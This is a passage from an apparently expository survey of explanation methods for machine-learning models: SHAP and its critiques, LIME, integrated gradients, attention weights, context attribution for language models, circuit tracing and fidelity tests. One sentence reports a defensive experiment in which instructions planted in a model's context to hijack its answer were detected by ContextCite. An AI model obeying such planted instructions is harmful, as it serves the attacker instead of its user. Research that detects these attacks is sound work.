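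Frye and colleagues, whose proposal Kumar and colleagues discuss, use causal knowledge to divide the points. They average only over orders in which causes are added before their effects. In the first example, D gets all 10 points and P gets none if D causes P, and the values swap if P causes D. This is sensible when the analyst knows the causes, but the result depends heavily on the analyst's causal assumptions.

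Interventional values seem the better choice for a faithful explanation. In this simple case the applicant can also act on them, because changing P alone would do nothing for her. Conditional values instead help show what the output reveals about a person, and they can give weight to a feature the model never received.

A reader cannot tell from the name "SHAP" which convention an analyst used. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional averages, but KernelSHAP calculates interventional ones because it assumes that the features are independent. The original TreeSHAP is meant to estimate conditional averages, while a later version calculates interventional ones. Even the original would usually give P zero in the example above, because a tree that never tests P contains no information about it. An analyst should therefore report the convention and the software version along with the reference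 input.

### What the values cannot tell an applicant

An applicant who reads "missed payment: 20 points" may conclude that without the missed payment she would have scored 60 and still been refused, when in fact she would have scored 40 and been approved. The 20 points are her Shapley value for the missed payment, which averages its effect over files with and without a high debt ratio, but her own file has a high debt ratio.

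Kumar and colleagues give an example in which even the sign of a Shapley value is misleading. A model with one feature computes 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets 2, the highest possible output, so the feature's Shapley value is +2. Someone who sees a large positive Shapley value for an above-average feature might try to increase the feature further, but any increase would lower the output.

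They also show that Shapley values can be uninformative when a model multiplies its features. If the features are independent and average zero, each gets an equal share of the product, whatever its own value. For example, if two such features have values of 100 and 0.01, their product is 1 and each gets 0.5. Adding 1 to the small feature would raise the output by 100, while adding 1 to the large one would raise it by 0.01. The equal split doesn't show which change would matter more, though it is defensible because the output would be zero if either feature were zero.

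Another of their objections is that people prefer some causes to others, and averaging ignores this. They borrow an example from the philosophy of explanation, in which a beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has either of two mutations. If it has both mutations, people cite the temperature, because the wings would not have grown without it. This objection is less damaging than it looks, because the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, which also ranks the temperature first. But the values do not show that the temperature was necessary and neither mutation was.

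People who work with these tools make such mistakes too. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what a SHAP analysis shows but still used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy.

### Irrelevant features with large weights

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that Shapley values can mislead even when every average is calculated exactly and the features vary independently. They judge the values by a logical standard. A set of features is *sufficient* if fixing those features at the applicant's values guarantees the decision, whatever the other features are. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed, and *irrelevant* otherwise. For the refused applicant, the only such set is {D, M},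 so S is irrelevant to the refusal.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest Shapley value. The model has four yes/no features, which can be illustrated with a made-up bank rule. The bank reviews an account if the holder is not exempt and exactly one of three warnings is on. Suppose a holder is not exempt and has no warnings. The bank does not review the account, and it would not review any account without warnings, so exemption is irrelevant to this decision. But if all 16 possible accounts are equally likely, exemption status gets a Shapley value of 0.172 and each warning gets −0.120.

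Exemption status gets 0.172 because the bank reviews three of the 16 possible accounts, and all three belong to holders who are not exempt. Learning that this holder is not exempt therefore doubles the chance of a review, from 3/16 to 3/8, before the lack of warnings reduces it to zero. The value correctly shows that this input raised the chance of a review, even though the bank does not review the account. The value also depends on the reference. If we compare the account with any account that the bank does review, exemption status gets zero, because neither holder is exempt.

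To measure how common this is, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all yes/no functions of four yes/no features except the two that always give the same answer, 65,534 in total. For 61.72% of these functions, Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in at least one of the function's 16 cases. The researchers found 105,184 such problems among about 1.05 million cases, so at most about a tenth of cases are affected. For 1.9% of functions, an irrelevant feature comes first in at least one case, as in the bank example. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the basic result to functions with any number of yes/no features.

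Because small functions chosen without regard to use may not resemble trained models, Huang and Marques-Silva also trained decision trees on six public data sets with yes/no features. An irrelevant feature was ranked too high in 3.1% of cases for one tree and in between 25% and 59.4% of cases for the other five. They also compared the SHAP software's results with exact Shapley values on these trees. The software put the features in exactly the right order in only 3.53% of 3,200 cases. An exact match is a demanding standard, since ten features make 45 pairs to put in order, and about 70% of cases had eight wrong pairs or fewer. But these errors are a reason not to read much into small differences between SHAP values.

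One could object that relevance and Shapley values measure different things and so need not agree. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, anticipate this objection and answer that a feature with no role in keeping or changing a decision should have no importance. They also prove that the smallest changes that would reverse a decision never include an irrelevant feature. Their answer is persuasive for a reader who wants to know what decided the case or what would reverse it. It is less persuasive for a reader who wants to know how far each feature moved the output from its average, which is what SHAP is defined to measure. A reader cannot tell from the label "feature importance" which of these questions a chart answers.

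Some of the counterexamples also depend on what the analyst chooses to explain. One model in the same paper assigns class 1 whenever the first feature is 1, and otherwise assigns class 0, 2 or 3. In a case where the first feature is 1 and the other two are 0, only the first feature is relevant, but its Shapley value is the closest to zero, at about −0.04, compared with −0.17 and −0.29 for the others. These values come from treating the class labels as quantities, as if class 3 were three times class 1. If we instead explain whether the case is in class 1, the first feature gets 0.5 and the other two get zero.

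### Corrected scores

In 2023 Marques-Silva and Huang called the whole concept of Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed". A year later, writing with Létoffé, they blamed only the characteristic function, which in SHAP uses an average output as the value of a set of features. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) keeps Shapley's formula and proposes several replacements for that function. It also describes a small change to the SHAP software that removes some of the known faults with a negligible effect on speed.

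*The Explanation Game* (2025) develops one of these replacements, modelled on the games that Shapley and Martin Shubik used to measure voting power. In those games, a coalition of voters either wins or loses. Here, a set of features has a value of 1 if it guarantees the decision and 0 otherwise. In the bank example, the three warnings now get 1/3 each and exemption status gets zero. In the loan example, D and M get 1/2 each and S gets zero.

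The corrected scores divide credit among the features for guaranteeing the decision, not for adding points to the loan score, so they can no longer show that a high debt ratio adds more points than a missed payment does. A set of features that secures the decision in 99% of cases counts for nothing until another feature brings that to 100%. The guarantee must also hold for every combination of values, including combinations that no real applicant has, so correlated features remain a problem.

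The new scores are also difficult to compute, because the software has to establish whether a set of features guarantees the decision, which is harder than averaging a sample of outputs. Huang and Marques-Silva had already argued that, even for some fairly restricted kinds of model, no fast method is likely to produce scores that are zero for exactly the irrelevant features. Létoffé and colleagues identify families of models for which the calculation is feasible.

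Popoola and Sheppard's 2026 survey still uses the standard definition of SHAP, which is based on the average output, so readers will assume that version unless the analyst names another.

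## Attributing the output of neural networks and language models

The methods so far need only the main model's inputs and outputs. Anyone who has access to a neural network's internal values can also calculate its *gradient*, which is the rate at which the output changes for a small change in each input. One backward pass through the network gives this rate for every input at once, even for an image with 10,000 pixels. Attribution then takes much less computation, but the result can still be badly wrong.

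### Why a plain gradient misleads

Suppose a network computes min(1, 2x), and we want to explain its output at x = 1. The output is 1 there and 0 at x = 0, so x produced all of it. But the output stops rising at x = 0.5, so the gradient at x = 1 is 0, and an attribution based on that gradient gives x a weight of 0. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a function of the same shape to show that gradients can miss an input that changed the output. The problem is common in practice because a network that outputs a probability flattens out as the probability approaches 1, so its gradients can be smallest for its most confident predictions.

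Gradients can also overcount. For x₁ × x₂ with both inputs at 1, each input has a gradient of 1, so the gradients add up to 2 although the output is 1. If we let the loan example's yes/no features take values between 0 and 1, the refused applicant's gradients are 60 for her high debt ratio (D), 40 for her missed payment (M) and 10 for her short credit history (S). These are the same double-counted weights that LIME gave in its narrowest neighbourhood.

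*Integrated gradients*, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, moves in a straight line from a reference input x′ to the explained case x and averages the gradient along the way. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the explained case. For min(1, 2x), the gradient is 2 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average is 1, so x gets 1. For x₁ × x₂, the gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which rises evenly from 0 to 1 along the line. Its average is 1/2, so each input gets 1/2.

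| Function | Explained case | Gradient × change in input | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, 2x) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ × x₂ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| min(x₁, x₂) | 1, 3 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Loan score (D, M, S) | 1, 1, 1 | 60, 40, 10 | 40, 20, 10 | 40, 20, 10 |

The reference is zero in every row. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both add up to the change in the output, but they divide it differently in the third row. Integrated gradients follow the straight line from zero to (1, 3), where x₁ is always the smaller input, so x₁ gets all the credit. Shapley values average over both orders of raising the inputs. When x₁ is raised first, the output rises only when x₂ does, so x₂ gets some of the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

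They argue for the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two inputs with identical roles and values. But the method still depends on assumptions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof of uniqueness fixes the kind of method and the path in advance.

In practice, the software replaces the integral with an average over 20 to 300 points. If the attributions don't add up to the change in output, the analyst needs more points. Even if they do add up, the individual attributions may still be wrong, and two choices can change them without changing their total.

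Integrated gradients attributes a network's output to input features by comparing the input with a reference, which the user must choose. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for pictures and a vector of zeros for text. Features that match the reference get an attribution of zero, so with a black reference image, a black cat's pixels get no credit even if the network recognises the cat by its colour.

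The other is how the network treats inputs that never occur. Suppose a lender's network computes 20D + 10S + 40D²M + 10. D is only ever 0 or 1, so D² equals D and every applicant gets the same score as before. But integrated gradients now gives D 46.7 and M 13.3, because the path passes through applicants with half a missed payment, where the two formulas differ. The Shapley values stay at 40 and 20. The same problem arises with text, since most points between a zero vector and a word's vector don't correspond to any word.

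Boosted trees need a different method altogether. Their output moves in steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Some older methods, such as DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, pass credit backwards through the network one layer at a time, using differences from the network's values on a reference input instead of gradients. They can therefore assign credit even where the output is flat and the gradient is near zero, but they can give different attributions for two networks that compute exactly the same function. Pictures made with gradient-based methods can also look convincing when they show little about the network, so researchers test them by randomizing the network's weights and checking whether the pictures change.

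### Attention weights

Many language networks contain attention layers, which seem to explain the network's output without a separate explanation method. An attention layer gives each position in a text a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on the weighted average of the internal states at those positions. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heat map of the words that mattered.

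Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with two other measures of each word's importance in recurrent networks, which process a text word by word. On film reviews, the rank correlation of attention with gradients averaged 0.37, and its correlation with the effect of removing each word was about 0.30. When they used a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. A likely reason for the difference is that a recurrent network's internal state at one word also carries information about neighbouring words, so the attention weight at that position applies to them as well.

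In a second experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network but replaced its attention weights with very different ones that left the prediction almost unchanged. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitutes highlighted "was", but both gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. They concluded that neither heat map could be taken to show why the network made its prediction.

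Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first experiment convincing but not the second. The network calculates its attention weights with parameters trained alongside the rest, so weights inserted afterwards, separately for each text, do not belong to any trained model. They also argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one. On some of the tasks, learned attention barely improved performance. In sorting news stories, a network with learned attention scored 0.964 on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, and one that weighted every position equally scored 0.960.

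Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. To test whether the new weights were as informative as the originals, they gave each set to a simple classifier that processes each word separately. On film reviews, the classifier scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. On hospital records about anaemia, it scored about the same with the alternative weights (0.932) as with the originals (0.931). Their results therefore support attention as an explanation on some tasks but not on others. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different attention weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

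Today's language models have many attention layers, each with several sets of weights, and how well these weights show which text a model used depends on the model. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) averaged the weights across all layers to find which sentences a model had used. This worked nearly as well as their own method on Llama-3-8B, but poorly on Phi-3-mini. Averaging attention weights takes little compute and gives a first guess, which an analyst has to check separately for each model by removing text and seeing how the output changes.

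### Which passage produced the answer?

A language model often answers a question from documents placed in its *context*, the text it receives with the question. Context attribution aims to identify the parts of that text that led to the answer, which may not be the parts that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and states something false, the misread sentence caused the statement, but no passage supports it.

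ContextCite adapts LIME's procedure to this question. The features are sources in the context, usually sentences, and each altered version of the context has an even chance of leaving out any given source. For each shortened context, ContextCite calculates the probability p of the original answer instead of generating a new one. It converts p to log(p / (1 − p)), which suits a linear model better because it has no upper or lower limit. It then fits the linear model with the Lasso, weighting every shortened context equally instead of by its closeness to the original.

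An analyst can apply the same steps to one sentence of the answer. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed only 32 shortened contexts for 98 source sentences. Normally 32 observations are too few to estimate 98 weights, but they are enough here because, as *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains, a model usually relies on only a few sources for a given passage, and the Lasso pushes the other weights to zero.

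An alternative is to remove one source at a time, which takes 98 runs here and fails when sources repeat each other. If either of two sentences is enough to produce the answer, removing just one changes nothing, so both get a weight of zero. ContextCite removes sources at random, so it sometimes removes both. If the answer scores 1 when either sentence is present and 0 otherwise, the linear fit gives each sentence a weight of 0.5.

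Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three data sets, covering questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that draw on several documents, and news summaries. With 32 shortened contexts, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradients, text similarity and removal of single sources. They also planted instructions in the context to hijack the answer, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

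Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation needed for single-source removal. *AttriBoT* (2024) reuses earlier calculations, scores large blocks of text before smaller ones, and can run the removals on a smaller model. The smaller that model is, the less its attributions match those of the model under study. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) looks for a provable limit on how many runs are needed to approximate every single-source effect at once.

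None of this helps when the language model already learned the removed information in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a manual that correctly describes a command in a programming library. If the model would have given the command without the manual, removing it has no effect, so the manual's score is near zero, like that of an irrelevant page.

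Trinh and colleagues took three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and trained them further on a set of cybersecurity documents. They posed 1,987 questions, each with three passages from those documents and three from material not included in the further training. They ran ContextCite, AttriBoT and two other methods before and after the extra training, and the rankings overlapped by only 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical. When they used the scores to guess which passages the model had already learned, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

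Trinh and colleagues call such attributions unfaithful. That seems too strong, because a near-zero score correctly indicates that removing the text would not have changed the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues present this as intended behaviour, since an answer the model drew from training should not be credited to the context. The guesses about prior learning also depend on a conversion rule that Trinh and colleagues added. But their warning matters because someone checking sources could see a low score and discard a passage that supports the answer.

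Repeated information causes a similar problem. On the largest model before the extra training, keeping only ContextCite's top passage recovered 57% of the accuracy that the full context added. But removing that passage lost only 7%, presumably because other passages supplied the same facts.

### Replacing part of the network with a more readable one

Context attribution shows which text mattered but not what the model did with it. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *circuit tracing*, a method that builds a surrogate of the network's internal steps. Language models alternate attention layers with blocks of small computing units. A single unit often responds to many unrelated things, so Anthropic's researchers trained a second network to imitate the blocks' output using a much larger set of *internal features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these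 features respond to one recognisable subject, such as Texas. (Researchers simply call them features, but they are patterns inside the network, not inputs such as a debt ratio.) The *replacement model* is the original network with these internal features in place of the blocks.

The best replacement model predicted the same next word or piece of a word as the original in about half of cases. That is low output fidelity for a surrogate, so the researchers make a corrected version for each prompt they study. This version reuses the attention weights from the original model's run and adds an *error term* wherever a block's output differs from its imitation. If a block outputs 40 and its imitation outputs 34, the error term is 6.

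The corrected version always matches the original on that prompt because the researchers built it to, so the match is not evidence of faithfulness. The contents of the error terms remain unexplained, which leaves a large gap in the explanation if much of the influence on the answer passes through them. The method also holds the attention weights fixed, so it cannot explain why the network gave more weight to one word than another.

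The better evidence comes from changing internal features in the original network. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model appeared to activate internal features for Texas and then answer "Austin". As a counterfactual test of this hidden step, the researchers replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". They said that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

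### SHAP on internal features

If a model's internal features are readable, an analyst might treat them as inputs and use SHAP to weight them. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tried this on GPT-2 Small, an old language model with 124 million parameters. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which broke the model's internal state at one layer into 32,768 features and rebuilt the state from them. They then trained a *probe*, a small separate classifier, on these features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and calculated SHAP values for its output. They also ran integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method.

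The researchers then increased each internal feature's activity inside GPT-2 and measured how this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The main comparison covered 116 internal features that were active often enough and that the probe used. With a nonlinear probe, the correlations between the three attribution methods' rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. The importance rankings from SHAP and integrated gradients each correlated with the measured effects at only 0.28. Neither method reliably predicted whether an internal feature would push GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful".

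Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right. For a linear probe it is no evidence, because the three methods reduce to the same formula.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also made pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit, and tested whether the attributions could identify the internal features that the edit had changed. When the edit added an emotional clause, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When the edit deleted the only emotional word, it did so 52% of the time, close to chance. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many internal features, each too slightly to detect.

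These results cover one small model, one layer, one task and 100 pairs of sentences. In addition, SHAP explained the probe, but the experiment measured GPT-2. A probe can use information that is present in GPT-2's internal state but has little effect on the next word GPT-2 predicts, so SHAP could be perfectly faithful to the probe and still fail this test. The study is therefore a good reason not to present a probe's attributions as an explanation of the language model, but a weaker reason to doubt SHAP itself.

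### Explaining a classifier of court judgments

El Kacemi and colleagues examined whether changing a model to reduce bias affects how well SHAP explains it. Their main model was LegalBERT, a language model trained on legal text, which they adapted to predict alleged violations from judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They trained a second version with a penalty meant to weaken stereotypes and repeated the comparison with five random starting points.

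The penalty did not make the predictions fairer. The average gap in positive predictions between groups went from 0.119 to 0.117 for ethnicity and from 0.149 to 0.156 for gender, both within the normal variation between runs. But the penalty did make the explanations worse. El Kacemi and colleagues kept the 10% of words or word pieces that SHAP ranked highest, masked the rest and measured how far the predicted probability moved. It moved by 0.128 for the original model and 0.180 for the penalised one. The penalised model did worse in all five runs, and integrated gradients gave the same pattern. A control version that paired the penalty's words at random had much the same effect, so the stereotypes were not the cause.

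I would be cautious about saying that SHAP became less faithful. If the penalty made the model rely on more words, a short list would reproduce its output less well even if SHAP ranked every word correctly. The masked texts are also unlike anything in a court file. For the original model, keeping 1% of the text moved the probability by 0.129, almost exactly as much as keeping 10%, which suggests that the masking itself had a large effect. The SHAP values were also rough, because El Kacemi and colleagues estimated weights for up to 512 words or word pieces from 128 altered versions of each text, in a sample of 200 judgments.

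The fairness result has its own weakness, because they assigned judgments to groups by keyword, which put 931 in one gender group and 69 in the other. Despite these doubts, the practical warning holds. An auditor who saw only the explanations would have noticed a consistent change after the debiasing and might have mistaken it for a change in fairness, even though the measured gaps between groups had barely moved.

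## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

A validator, the person who checks a model before others rely on it, seldom knows the correct feature weights. The usual tests therefore compare the explanation with what the main model does when someone changes its inputs, training data or internal numbers. An explanation can pass any one of these tests and still be wrong, so a validator normally runs several, starting with the easiest to run.

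### Error near the case

The easiest way to check a surrogate is to measure how far its predictions are from the main model's on cases like the one it explains. These should be new cases that LIME did not use to fit the surrogate, and the error should be in the units of the score. R² is not enough, because it rises when the neighbourhood shrinks, as it did in the loan example.

One of the LIME surrogates for the refused applicant gave 52 points to her high debt ratio, 32 to her missed payment and 10 to her short credit history. If only one of these features changes, the surrogate's prediction is within 6.4 points of the true score and always gives the right decision. For an applicant with only the short history, it predicts −5.6, but the true score is 20. The validator can therefore approve the surrogate for questions about single changes to her file, but not for comparing her with someone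 with a clean file.

SHAP values and integrated gradients add up by construction to the difference between the model's outputs for the case and the reference, so a matching total is no evidence that the individual values are right.

A surrogate can have a small error and still be unfaithful, as the rule about store cards showed. Suppose a lender's model adds 20 points for a high debt ratio and doesn't use the postcode, but everyone in one postcode has a high debt ratio and nobody elsewhere does. A surrogate that adds 20 points for the postcode then predicts every score perfectly. So does one that adds 10 points for each feature, or one that adds 70 for the debt ratio and subtracts 50 for the postcode. Testing on other customers won't expose these surrogates if the same pattern holds among them. The validator has to change the postcode in a customer's file, leave the debt ratio alone, and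 query the main model again. The model's score will stay the same, while the surrogates that give weight to the postcode will predict a change.

### Removing the top-ranked features

If an explanation correctly identifies the features that mattered, removing them should change the output more than removing other features. Removing a feature usually means replacing its value with a neutral one, such as its average. The validator removes the top few features, reruns the main model and records the change, then does the same with features picked at random. This comparison is needed because replacing almost any feature changes the output a little.

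Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, ran this test on models that predict whether a shipment of medical supplies travels by air or by land and sea. They had 5,964 shipments with 47 features, and trained six models, including neural networks, a random forest and boosted trees. They replaced the top-ranked features with their training averages and compared the result with 20 random orders of removal. With five features removed, the averages over the six models were:

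| Features removed | Change in predicted probability | Predictions that flipped | Change in probability with realistic values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five by SHAP | 18.3 points | 22.5% | 19.3 points |
| Top five by LIME | 16.3 points | 17.8% | 17.9 points |
| Five at random | 4.7 points | 5.2% | 5.9 points |

The basic test uses averages that no real shipment has, such as 0.12, even though 43 of the 47 features are yes/no entries, most of them for the destination country. Balfaqih and Arief therefore repeated the test with values drawn from the training data, which keeps each of these entries at 0 or 1. The last column shows the results. The gap remained, and the SHAP ranking beat all 20 random orders for every model in every repetition.

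This is good evidence that both methods picked out features that the models use. But random removal is a weak baseline when most features barely matter. Only four features describe the shipment's quantity, unit price, weight and value, and five features picked at random from 47 miss all four about 63% of the time. A ranking could beat random removal while putting several important features in the wrong order. The test also ignores the size of the weights. An explanation that gave the refused applicant 69 points for D, 1 for M and 0 for S would get the same result as one that gave 40, 20 and 10, because the order is the same. An average over many shipments is also weak evidence that the explanation of any one shipment is right.

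Without the random comparison, a removal score is hard to interpret. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, audited models that classify malnutrition in the regions of Madagascar from 83 features. They replaced the top-ranked features with averages and calculated

fidelity = 1 − |change in output| / |original output|

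For an XGBoost model explained with SHAP, this score was 0.620 with three features removed and still 0.620 with 82 removed. LIME's scores were almost identical. A score of 0.62 means that the output changed by 38% on average, and removing the 79 additional features changed it no further.

Ralinirina and colleagues attribute the flat score to overconfidence. They argue that when a model's predictions are always close to 0 or 1, removing features shifts them by about the same fraction whichever features are removed. A flat score could also mean that the model relies on very few features and the explanation found them, which would be a success. Removing three features at random would help to distinguish these possibilities, but the audit reports no such comparison. There is some reason to suspect overconfidence, because SHAP gave every feature a weight of zero in some cases where the model was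 nearly certain, which makes the choice of the top three arbitrary in those cases.

Ralinirina and colleagues also misinterpret the fidelity score in their audit. They treat a score near 1 as a sign that the top-ranked features matter, but by their formula it means that removing those features barely changed the output. LIME scored 0.984 on a neural network with three features removed, which they take as proof that those three are important. The output changed by only 1.6%, compared with about 27% when they removed nearly all the features. They then average fidelity with a measure of stability to produce a "Trust Score", which therefore rises when the top-ranked features have less effect. A validator can catch such a mistake by first scoring a deliberately bad explanation and checking that it scores worse.

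### Testing relations instead of answers

Software testers have a technique for programs whose correct output nobody knows. In *metamorphic testing*, they check whether outputs change in the expected way when the input changes. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, applied it to SHAP and LIME. They trained 85 models on each of two data sets, one of California house prices and one of wine quality, and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best. That left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine. They then shifted one feature at a time by a fixed amount and counted how often each expected relation failed:

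| Expected relation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top-ranked feature moves the output more than shifting the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, shifting it moves both outputs in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| Shifting a feature with almost no weight changes very little | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
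| The effects of the top two features are in the same ratio as their weights | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

(A fifth relation covers pairs of models that name different top features.) On the house data, ranking features by weight matched ranking them by measured effect fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME. The correlation was only about 0.3 on the wine data, whose eleven chemical measurements are correlated. Random weights would score about zero, so the explanations contained information in both cases. The sizes of the weights matched the measured effects much less closely than their order did.

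Spieker and colleagues caution that a violation does not always mean the explanation is wrong, and the loan example supports this. The applicant's Shapley values for D and M have a ratio of 2, but removing each in turn lowers her score by 60 and 40, a ratio of 1.5. The Shapley values are correct by their own definition, but they fail the last relation if the tolerance is narrow. They can also fail the third relation. If a score rises by one point for each percentage point of debt, SHAP assigns zero to the debt ratio of someone whose ratio is exactly average, even though changing that ratio changes the score.

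These tests favour LIME somewhat, because small shifts measure how steeply the output changes near the case, which LIME also estimates. They are most useful for finding out how readers can properly use the numbers. If the ratio test fails 70% of the time, nobody should tell an applicant that one feature mattered twice as much as another.

### Unrealistic inputs and retraining

Like LIME's sampling, every test that replaces feature values can produce impossible cases. In the freight test, every entry could have a realistic value and the shipment could still be bound for two countries at once. If the output then changes, the test can't show whether the cause was the loss of an important feature or the strangeness of the input.

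*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes training a new model on the altered data so that the altered inputs are no longer strange to it. The procedure is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Rank the features in every training and test case with the explanation method.
2. Replace the top-ranked share, say 30%, with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training cases and measure its accuracy on the altered test cases.
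4. Repeat with larger shares, and with features removed at random.

If accuracy falls much faster than it does under random removal, the method has found features that carry information. In a test on artificial data that removed the useless features first, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features were gone and removal reached the useful ones. The reverse test, "keep and retrain", gives the new model only the top-ranked features, from which it should still be able to learn.

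Retraining takes a lot of computation. Comparing four methods at five levels of removal takes 100 training runs if each setting is trained five times, as in the benchmark. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still rates retraining among the more defensible tests because it controls for unfamiliar inputs.

But retraining introduces its own error when features duplicate one another. If we remove the debt ratio from every file in the postcode example and retrain, the new model will learn to use the postcode and lose no accuracy. The result would suggest that the debt ratio did not matter, even though it was the only feature the original model used. The 2018 benchmark paper acknowledges that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is gone.

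*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied the ROAR test to small photographs and found no loss of accuracy for integrated gradients and two other methods until 70% of the pixels were removed. The methods that did best produced smooth maps, and smoothing another method's maps brought it up to their level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps. A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels in a photograph are nearly identical, so the new model can recover missing pixels from the neighbours that a finely speckled map leaves in place, whereas a blurry map removes whole areas. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) adds that ROAR's results sometimes contradict what theory predicts about the methods.

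The bigger difficulty for a validator is that the retrained models are not the one that made the decision. As *GANMEX* (2020) points out, ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of a data set. That can help an analyst choose a method for a certain kind of data, but it can't confirm an explanation of the model that refused the applicant.

### Models whose weights are known

A more direct test is to run the explanation method on a model that people can read and compare the weights it estimates with the model's actual weights. The easiest version, which any validator can do in an afternoon, checks the software. For a linear model with independent features, each SHAP value should equal the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its average. Balfaqih and Arief compared their KernelSHAP program with this formula on a logistic regression, using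 the linear score before it is converted to a probability, and the errors were below 0.000005.

Sun, Sudjianto and Zhang used harder test models in *Evaluating Perturbation-based Post-hoc Explainer Fidelity Using Inherently Interpretable Models*. One was a small neural network with two layers of 20 units, trained on a German data set of 1,000 credit applicants. Each unit's output is zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it, so the network divides the possible applicants into regions and applies an exact linear formula within each. Software can extract those formulas. Sun and colleagues penalised large weights to different degrees, producing networks with from 11 to 634 regions. They then compared the extracted formulas with LIME and SHAP explanations for 50 applicants.

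Agreement fell steadily as the number of regions grew. One measure was the share of the top five features that the explanation put in exactly the right position. At 634 regions, it averaged 0.128 for LIME and 0.188 for SHAP, or less than one feature in five. That is better than the 0.05 expected by chance with 20 features, but far too low for a lender that wants to list the reasons for a decision about a customer in order of importance.

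The most complicated network was also a poor model. Beyond about 150 regions, the networks fitted their training data more closely but did worse on new applicants, so a bank would probably have rejected the 634-region network. The comparison is also stricter on SHAP than it looks, because the extracted formula describes only the applicant's own region, while SHAP compares her with reference cases that mostly lie in other regions. With more regions, the two can differ more even when both are calculated correctly. The low scores are therefore strong evidence against reading SHAP values as a description of the model near one case, but weaker evidence that SHAP fails at its own task.

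Sun and colleagues also tested four types of readable model on ten data sets, using a rank correlation that gives more weight to the top of the list. For LIME, the correlation ranged from −0.04 to 0.998, and both extremes came from different types of model on the same data set, which covers the toxicity of chemicals to aquatic life. For SHAP, it ranged from −0.01 to 0.96. Because results vary so widely, a good result on one model is weak evidence of a good result on another. The test model should therefore resemble the main model as closely as possible in its type, number of features and strength of interactions. Carmichael and Scheirer's work on artificial models supports this, since errors grew with interactions. Even with a close match, the validator has tested the method and not the particular explanation, because the true weights of the main model remain unknown.

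### Randomizing the model

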